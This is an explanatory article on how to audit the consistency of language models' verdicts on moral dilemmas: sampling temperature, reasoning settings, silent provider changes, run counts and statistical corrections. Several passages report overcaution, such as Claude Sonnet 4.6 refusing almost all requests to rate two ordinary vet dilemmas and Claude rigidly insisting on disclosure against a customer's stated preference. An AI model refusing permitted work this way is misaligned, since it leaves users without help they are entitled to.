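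A reasoning setting can change whether a model answers. With reasoning off or effort low, Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all of 480 requests to rate two dilemmas about a vet. With the 8,000-token reasoning budget, it refused none in tests run during the same period. Turning on the budget also added exactly 29 tokens to Anthropic's input count for each prompt. The study suggests that whatever Anthropic's system adds may explain the change in refusals, but cannot confirm it.

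### Seeds, token probabilities and reasoning text

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so that sampling the same probabilities twice gives the same tokens. Neither Madur nor *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* lists a seed among the settings for its requests. A seed would not guarantee the same verdict on a hosted model, because the probabilities can change with the batch. For example, a draw of 0.61 might select "permissible" whenever that verdict's probability is above 61%. If rounding lowers the probability from 62% to 59%, the same draw selects "wrong".

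Whether an auditor can see token probabilities depends on the provider. Anthropic did not expose them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens on the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that Costa and colleagues tested, but its newer reasoning models may not do the same. Madur and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* both relied on repeated answers from hosted models, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* read scores directly only from two open-weight models.

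Large American providers also rarely return full reasoning traces. Madur received summaries from OpenAI and short, summary-like text from Anthropic. Google returned reasoning text on request, but Madur does not specify whether it was complete. Together AI, which hosts open models, returned the full traces of DeepSeek and Qwen. According to the forum post, developers using Opus 4.7 see no reasoning text unless they ask for a summary.

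These differences can distort comparisons between models. Madur searched the reasoning text for words associated with particular ethical frameworks, such as "utilitarian" or "categorical imperative". All 298 of DeepSeek's traces contained such words, but only 25 of Claude's 286 did. Among the traces that did, the dominant framework matched the one the model named in its answer 92% of the time for DeepSeek and 24% for Claude. Madur warns against concluding that Claude misreports its framework, because the 24% comes from 25 short texts that often express moral ideas in ordinary language.

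An auditor also can't use a summary to test whether a trace decides the verdict. Those tests involve cutting the trace halfway or moving it from one prompt to another, which requires the exact text the model wrote. A summary may contain sentences the model never wrote.

### The same name can hide a change

Even if an auditor fixes every setting, the provider may change something the auditor cannot see. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* sent identical prompts to three models on two occasions, with temperature 1 and reasoning off.

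| Model | Time between the two runs | Pairs of readable answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% |

Luna's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI changed the model. If Luna gave one answer with a probability of 92% on every prompt, two runs a minute apart would agree about as often. The length of the gap between runs doesn't seem to matter. Luna's answers matched in 85.7% of the pairs collected about 14 days apart and in 82.5% of those collected about three days apart. The second figure is based on only 126 pairs, so the difference is within sampling error.

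High agreement doesn't rule out a change, because the comparison left out the 19% to 26% of pairs in which at least one answer was missing or unreadable. A model that answered a question in July and refused it in August would not count as having changed its answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did change while its name stayed the same. The researcher repeated 768 matched trials in June and August through the same command-line program, whose added text differed only in its date and version stamps. At low effort, the model reasoned in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. At maximum effort in August, it reasoned in every run but wrote about 80% as much as it had at low effort in June, so the maximum setting did not reproduce the earlier low-effort behavior.

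With reasoning off, the effect of option order on the model's answers fell by about half over seven weeks, from 0.176 to 0.091 on a scale that runs to 1. That estimate comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found similar drops. The bias towards answering "no" stayed at 0.273, so an auditor who tracked only that bias would have seen no change. The model also began refusing to answer the two dilemmas about the vet.

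According to Anthropic's documentation, which the study quotes, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The systems around the model can change, including the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, though the company describes the effects as minor. The study found no announcement of the changes it measured and could not identify their cause. The weights may well have stayed the same, but an auditor who saved the model's name, the prompt and every setting would still have got different results in August.

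### Running an open model on one's own machines

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model can control nearly everything that a hosted service hides. The weights stay the same because nobody else can edit the auditor's copy. The auditor chooses the number format, GPU, software version and sampling rule, and can process requests one at a time or run many at once with batch-invariant computation. The auditor can also read the full reasoning trace and the score of every token, edit traces, and steer the model's activations.

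This lets an auditor separate the effect of wording from random variation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* had Qwen3.6-35B rate moral dilemmas using many logically equivalent question forms. For 69% of the forms, every repeat gave the same result. But the model's stance varied between forms by 0.345 on a scale from −1 to 1, so nearly all of its inconsistency came from the form of the question. The hosted models gave identical ratings to repeats of a question only 40% of the time on average.

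Open weights alone don't provide this control. Madur used open versions of DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5, but ran them on Together AI's servers, where the company chose the hardware and batches. Running Qwen3.5 independently would be demanding because its 397 billion parameters take up almost 800 gigabytes in BF16, at two bytes each.

An auditor also learns little about a hosted model by testing a different, downloaded one. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, reasoning cut the variation between question forms by more than half in Qwen, from 0.40 to 0.18, but did not change it in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. Since two open models of similar size responded so differently to the same setting, neither is a reliable guide to how Claude or GPT would respond.

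When companies sell an open model as a service, an auditor's private copy still lacks the provider's hidden instructions, safety filters and changing server load. A filter may refuse users' requests that the auditor's copy answers, and updating the filter would not change the auditor's results.

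## Which decoding settings should a consistency audit use?

A model that slightly favours one of two one-word verdicts, with a margin of 0.5, repeats its verdict 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 53% of the time at 1. Published moral studies have used both temperatures and several in between. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) used 0.5 in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, which asked 15 models how strongly they agreed with utilitarian statements, such as that innocent people must sometimes die if this saves more people overall. The table lists the temperatures used in five studies, the reasons for them, and how often two runs would agree at each one with a margin of 0.5.

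| Study | Temperature | Reason | Runs per prompt | Two runs agree at a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | 0.1 | Keeps randomness consistent across models, whose ranking did not change with temperature | 10 | 99% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 0.4 | Balances consistency with nuanced reasoning | 3, or 15 on a sample of 200 cases | 65% |
| Marraffini and colleagues | 0.5 | Tests whether a preference survives random variation | 10 | 61% |
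| *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* | 0.7 | Imitates realistic deployment | 100 | 56% |
| Scherrer and colleagues | 1 | Samples from the model's own distribution | 5 or 10 | 53% |

The last column holds only for one-token verdicts, and Marraffini and colleagues let their models reason first. Even so, a reader comparing the studies' stability figures directly could mistake a difference in settings for a difference between models.

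A higher temperature makes a model's text more varied, but nothing suggests that it makes the reasoning more nuanced. Marraffini and colleagues report that temperature zero made no relevant difference, but their main results are average ratings, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

### Near zero, as deployed, or at 1?

The case for a temperature near zero is mostly practical. The auditor needs few repeats, can usually reproduce the answers later, and can attribute most changed verdicts to a changed prompt. Even *Stochastic CHAOS*, which argues against deterministic evaluation, accepts that identical outputs are very valuable for debugging, checking that an update has not altered a system, and some scientific audits. Costa and colleagues report that models keep the same ranking at different temperatures, though their evidence covers only five OpenAI models.

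Low temperature hides rare verdicts, however. If a model gives a harmful verdict in 2% of runs at temperature 1, an auditor who runs the prompt 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. At temperature 0.1, the same verdict would almost never appear if it were a single token. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic safety tests likewise underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous answers.

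Testing at the deployed settings shows the behavior users encounter. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* treats the model, the software around it, the sampling rule and the available tools as one system, because the same model can behave differently in another configuration. This seems right for anyone deciding whether to use a particular product. But a temperature of 0.7 with a researcher's own prompt only approximates deployment, and the researchers chose 0.7 partly because it lies in the middle of the range where most of their models varied noticeably. A deployment test needs the product's own prompt, filters and reasoning setting, and its results may stop applying when the company changes any of them. It also can't show whether one model has firmer leanings than another if their products run at different temperatures.

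Sampling at temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Scherrer and colleagues define the probability of a choice as the total probability of all the texts that express it. Nobody can list all those texts, so they estimate the total by sampling answers at temperature 1 and counting how often each choice appears.

When the verdict comes first, token probabilities give the same information as sampled verdicts with much less noise. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the two methods in a study of consumer demand, using 1,000 runs at each temperature. At temperature 1, the average token probability for Pampers nappies was almost the same as the share of runs that chose them, but the individual choices varied far more. A sampled choice counts as either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is 0.49 when the true share is 60%, whereas the probability may hardly change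 from run to run.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used first-token probabilities to study moral choices without repeated sampling. This required them to switch reasoning off in all five models, and they acknowledge that a model may reach a different conclusion if it elaborates first.

A consistency audit has little reason to use temperatures above 1. In the Pampers study, the model gave erratic and nonsensical responses above 1.8. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested transplant dilemmas at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, and the researchers resampled whenever a model returned gibberish. Resampling until a clear answer appears removes a kind of instability that an audit should count.

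Temperature 1 is the best default for measuring a model's leaning, and the product's own settings are best for measuring what users get. The two may be the same for reasoning models that accept only temperature 1. A run near temperature zero is also useful because it shows whether the verdict changes when sampling randomness is nearly removed, but it can't replace either of the other settings.

### Is variation on a hard case a fault?

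Some researchers expect a good model to vary in its answers. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 680 scenarios in which neither action was clearly preferable, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They expected models to be uncertain about these scenarios, and most were. Surprisingly, the choices of a group of large models, including GPT-4 and Claude, split about 80 to 20 on average, which the researchers interpreted as a clear preference.

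In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) argue that models are too sure of themselves on dilemmas where people hesitate. They gave 32 open models scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They then made the models less predictable by randomly dropping some of the connections that determine which parts of the text a model attends to. At the higher of two dropout rates, 24 of the 32 moved closer to people's preferences in a large survey.

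This result is weaker support for uncertain verdicts than it appears. Suppose one model chooses "Case 1" with 90% probability in every scenario, and another chooses "Case 1" with 90% probability in half of them and "Case 2" with 90% probability in the rest. Both are equally sure of each answer, but only the second responds to the facts. Kwon and colleagues found that dropout made models more like the second one, with answers that depended more on the scenario, while the average uncertainty about each scenario hardly changed. The models may therefore have matched people better because they responded more to the differences between cases, not because they became less sure of each verdict.

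The human comparison is also limited because, when 60% of people choose one option, the split may reflect disagreement between people who would each give the same answer every time. A model that matches the 60% by sampling can give the same user different answers on different days.

The opposing view is that a coin flip can't guide anyone. Two customers with identical problems would get opposite treatment, and neither could learn why. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* builds this objection into a decisiveness score. If p is the share of runs in which a model takes a given action, the score at one level of stakes is

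D = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

The score is 0 if a model splits evenly between two actions, 0.36 if it splits 80 to 20, and 1 if it always does the same thing. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's assistant about its data policy, and the assistant must either disclose a detail or only link to the policy. Six of nine models scored below 0.20, which means their choices were split more evenly than about 72 to 28.

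The score doesn't depend on which answer a model gives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the detail and Kimi K2.6 withheld it 85% to 90% of the time, yet both were among the top overall scorers on that scenario. A model that always waits for a human can also count as decisive. But a model can be too firm. Claude still insisted on disclosing the detail after learning that the internal documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online. The researchers warn that training models to raise these scores might encourage rigid rule-following.

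The two views conflict less if we distinguish stating uncertainty from choosing a verdict at random. If a model says in every run that the case is close and that it leans slightly towards "permissible", users can see its uncertainty. If it instead declares the act permissible in 60% of runs and wrong in 40%, each user sees only one confident verdict. Similarly, a hospital might defend an announced lottery for a kidney, but could hardly defend software that secretly picked a patient at random. An audit should therefore allow "unsure" as a verdict and count how often the model uses it.

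Wasson and colleagues offer a test of whether a model's variation could express several coherent moral views. They had models compare every pair among seven kinds of moral violation, such as disloyalty and cruelty, and choose the worse one. If a model draws its answers from a mixture of consistent rankings, the rates of its choices limit one another. For example, if it judges A worse than B in 80% of draws and B worse than C in 80%, both judgments must hold in at least 60% of draws, so it must judge A worse than C at least 60% of the time.

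Five models each judged 12 sets of violations. Only 13 of the 60 sets of choices passed the mixture test, which checks whether a blend of several rankings could explain them. In 36 sets, the model followed a single ranking in a majority of its choices on each pair, but in only 8 did it do so at least 90% of the time. Neither a blend of rankings nor occasional slips from a steady one therefore explains most of the variation. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or whether the choices fitted one at all, in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

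The right behaviour depends on how the system is used. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a mixture of rankings may suit a system that serves many people with different values, while one ranking, applied consistently, may suit high-stakes work governed by a protocol. An auditor can measure the variation without deciding which behaviour is appropriate, but has to decide that before calling the variation a failure.

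### How many runs are enough?

Studies of AI moral verdicts often run each question three times. Liu and colleagues did this, as did Madur, who describes the repeats mainly as a check on noise in individual calls. If a model gives one verdict 80% of the time and the other 20%, three runs all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%. Five runs, the number Bonagiri and colleagues used, all agree 33% of the time. The table shows what different numbers of runs can establish when there are two possible verdicts.

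| Runs | Standard error at an even split | Chance that an 80-to-20 case looks unanimous | Share of other verdicts still plausible after unanimous runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 52% | up to 63% |
| 10 | 16 points | 11% | up to 26% |
| 15 | 13 points | 4% | up to 18% |
| 100 | 5 points | under 0.1% | up to 3% |

The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. The last column gives the highest rate at which the model could return other verdicts and still produce n unanimous runs at least 5% of the time. Even if three runs all agree, the model might favour the other verdict.

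Counting the cases that vary in three runs understates how many are uncertain, because an uncertain case can get the same verdict all three times. In Madur's study, up to seven of 100 scenarios varied within a configuration. If every uncertain case split 80 to 20 between two verdicts, it would take about 15 such cases to produce seven that varied.

The best way to divide a fixed number of requests depends on whether the auditor wants an overall disagreement rate or information about particular cases. Suppose a fifth of all cases are exact ties and the model never varies on the rest, so two runs disagree on 10% of cases. With 1,000 requests, an auditor could run 500 cases twice each and estimate this rate with a standard error of 1.3 points. Running 20 cases 50 times each would give a standard error of 4.5 points, because so small a sample could easily contain too many or too few ties. But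 two runs can't reliably show which cases are ties, so an auditor who needs to know about particular cases has to run those many times.

Comparing two versions of one case takes more runs than measuring a single version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 40% to 60%, an auditor needs about 95 runs of each version. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 runs of each.

With only one run per prompt at each setting, an audit cannot distinguish a temperature effect from chance. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) includes earlier data from 17 prompts, each run once at each of six temperatures from 0 to 0.5. One measure of the model's internal activity was 0.457 at temperature 0 and 0.508 at 0.5, with uneven values in between. The paper is right that, without repeats, these data cannot establish that temperature makes no difference.

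Repeated runs can also predict which cases are fragile under rewording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed normalized entropy from 14 of their 15 answers to each case and used the remaining answer as the baseline for counting flips, so one unusual answer could not raise both the entropy and the flip count. The fitted chance that an edit would flip the verdict was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05, depending on the model, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. An audit run only near temperature zero would lose much of this predictive information.

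### Removing sampling noise from a wording test

When an auditor runs several paraphrases of a case, the observed share of each verdict will differ between them even if the paraphrasing has no effect. The stability score in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* corrects for this.

An audit can score each run as 1 if the model takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. If the true share of 1s is p, the mean score is p, and so is the mean squared score, because 1 and 0 equal their own squares. The variance of one run is the mean square minus the square of the mean, p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance of the average of n independent runs is p(1 − p)/n.

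The observed share for each paraphrase is its true share plus a sampling error. Since the errors are independent of the true shares, the variances add:

expected variance of observed shares = variance of true shares + p(1 − p)/n

The score takes the variance of the five paraphrases' shares, subtracts p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average share, and sets any negative result to zero. It then divides by 0.30, the largest variance five shares can have, which occurs when two are 0 and three are 1. Finally, it averages the results over the five levels of stakes, takes the square root and subtracts that from 1, so a score of 1 means that wording made no detectable difference.

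Suppose that, at one level of stakes, the five paraphrases produce the action in 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of runs. The variance of these shares is 0.00625, but the score depends on how many runs were used to calculate them.

| Runs per paraphrase | Noise subtracted | Variance left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.00375 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0060 | 0.86 |

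With 20 runs, sampling error could easily explain the whole spread, so the score is perfect. This means only that the test didn't detect instability, not that the verdicts are stable, so an auditor should report the number of runs alongside the score. Even 100 runs per paraphrase can miss a small effect. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an even split, a test on one level of stakes would detect the variation only about 31% of the time. The study has more power because it pools five levels.

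The correction is designed to remove resampling noise, so a model that randomly chooses to act half the time under every paraphrase gets a stability score of 1. The decisiveness score is meant to detect this randomness, but it pools the paraphrases before computing p. If a model always chooses to act under two paraphrases and never under the other three, p is 40% and decisiveness is only 0.04, although the model never varies on any one prompt. An auditor can separate randomness on a single prompt from sensitivity to wording by computing decisiveness for each paraphrase and then averaging.

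The same algebra shows how much a rewording adds to a flip rate. If a verdict has share p under one wording and q under another, two answers to different wordings differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The noise floors of the two wordings are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). Subtracting their average leaves

excess flips = (p − q)²

A rewording that moves the share of runs giving a particular verdict from 50% to 60% adds only 1 percentage point to the flip rate, and one that moves it from 50% to 80% adds 9. Flip rates from single answers will therefore miss many moderate shifts. With repeated runs, the change in the share is a clearer measure.

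### Majority votes and averages

Self-consistency decoding asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* credits the method to Wang and colleagues, who found that voting over separately sampled reasoning traces greatly improved results on school mathematics problems. Voting helps because wrong traces tend to give many different answers, while correct ones give the same number.

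If a model gives one verdict on a moral case 60% of the time and the other verdict 40% of the time, the majority of eleven answers will favour the more common verdict 75% of the time. Two such majorities agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, compared with 52% for two single answers.

| Verdict split | Two single answers agree | Two majorities of eleven agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
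| 60 to 40 | 52% | 63% |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 98% |
| 95 to 5 | 91% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting stabilizes verdicts most when the model moderately favors one, and it doesn't help when the model is equally likely to give either. It improves a product if users need consistent treatment and the operator is willing to defend the more common verdict. A company that sorts complaints might reasonably pay for eleven answers to each one and use the most common. On mathematics problems, voting also makes answers more accurate when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. A contested dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so the majority verdict is only the one the model gives more often.

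If the deployed system gives single answers, majority voting in an audit hides variation that users see. When a model gives one verdict 80% of the time and the other 20%, two single answers agree 68% of the time, but two majorities of eleven answers agree 98% of the time. Voting can also make a model look more sensitive to wording. If one wording gives "permissible" 60% of the time and another gives it 40%, single answers to the two differ 52% of the time, but majorities of eleven differ 63% of the time. Voting reduces the random variation within each wording, which makes the difference between wordings easier to detect.

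Averaging over wordings has the opposite danger, because it can hide inconsistency. Scherrer and colleagues average each model's choices over six question forms, which combine three phrasings with two orders of the options. This cancels a bias towards whichever option comes first. But suppose a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when B does. The 60% average looks like a mild, settled view that A is worse, even though the model's preference reverses with the order. Scherrer and colleagues guard against this by separately measuring how consistent the choices are across question forms.

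Wasson and colleagues found that averaging could create order across a whole set of choices. When they averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have coherent rankings, all with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people in an earlier study ranked them. Gemini's averaged choices passed the mixture test, though none of its 12 separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings from individual sets.

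Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 average scores because the answers varied too much. One was Falcon 40B's average agreement with impartial concern for others, which was 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7. The standard deviation was 2.76, close to the maximum of about 3, so most answers must have been near the ends of the scale rather than near the average. They were right not to interpret this average, but in a consistency audit the variation would be the main result. It would also need to be separated by source, because the standard deviation combines repeated runs, different statements and six prompt versions. Some of those versions reversed the scale, so a model that always picked the same number could look very inconsistent.

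### A protocol for each purpose

The right settings follow from what the auditor wants to learn.

| Purpose | Settings | Runs of each prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a service has changed | Temperature zero where allowed, otherwise the fixed default | 10, spread over several days | Changes in the most common verdict, beside changes between repeats |
| Describe what users get | The product's own prompt, temperature and reasoning setting | 2 on many cases, 100 on the most important | Two-run agreement and the share of refusals |
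| Measure the model's leaning | Temperature 1 without truncation | 100, or one reading of token probabilities if the verdict comes first | Share of each verdict, with a confidence interval |
| Test the effect of wording or reasoning | Either of the two settings above, identical in every condition | 100 on selected cases | Change in the share, beside the noise floor |

An auditor should fix the list of verdicts before starting, include "unsure", and count refusals and unreadable answers separately. Human readers should check how free-form answers are sorted into verdicts, because sorting errors add false flips.

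An audit has to measure its noise floor in the same session as the comparison. The auditor can send, in random order, the original prompt, an identical copy, the reworded prompt and the version with the options reversed, so that a change in the service or its load affects them all alike. The noise floor is then the difference between the original and its copy, measured in exactly the same way as the difference between the original and the rewording.

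Where the model allows it, the auditor should run every version with reasoning off and on, using the same model and, if possible, the same temperature. Each mode needs its own noise floor, since reasoning may change how often a model repeats its verdict. An extra condition with an arbitrary format change, such as moving the instructions to another part of the prompt, helps show whether reasoning changes verdicts more than such a change does.

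An audit of 200 cases might start with ten runs of each of two wordings in both reasoning modes, which takes 8,000 requests. The auditor then collects 100 fresh answers per wording and mode for the 20 cases with the closest splits, which takes another 8,000. As with Madur's disputed cases, only the second batch should count towards the result. The total of 16,000 is between the 10,500 trials per model in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* and the 30,000 requests per model that Costa and colleagues made.

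An audit report should state the model's exact name, the dates, the provider, the full prompt, the temperature and top-p values sent, the reasoning setting and the average number of reasoning tokens. For each case, it should give the number of runs and the share of runs that gave each verdict, before any voting or averaging. Results for easy and close cases should be in separate columns, since many easy cases can hide instability in a few close ones. Publishing the raw answers, as Madur did, lets other researchers apply a different measure without repeating the runs.
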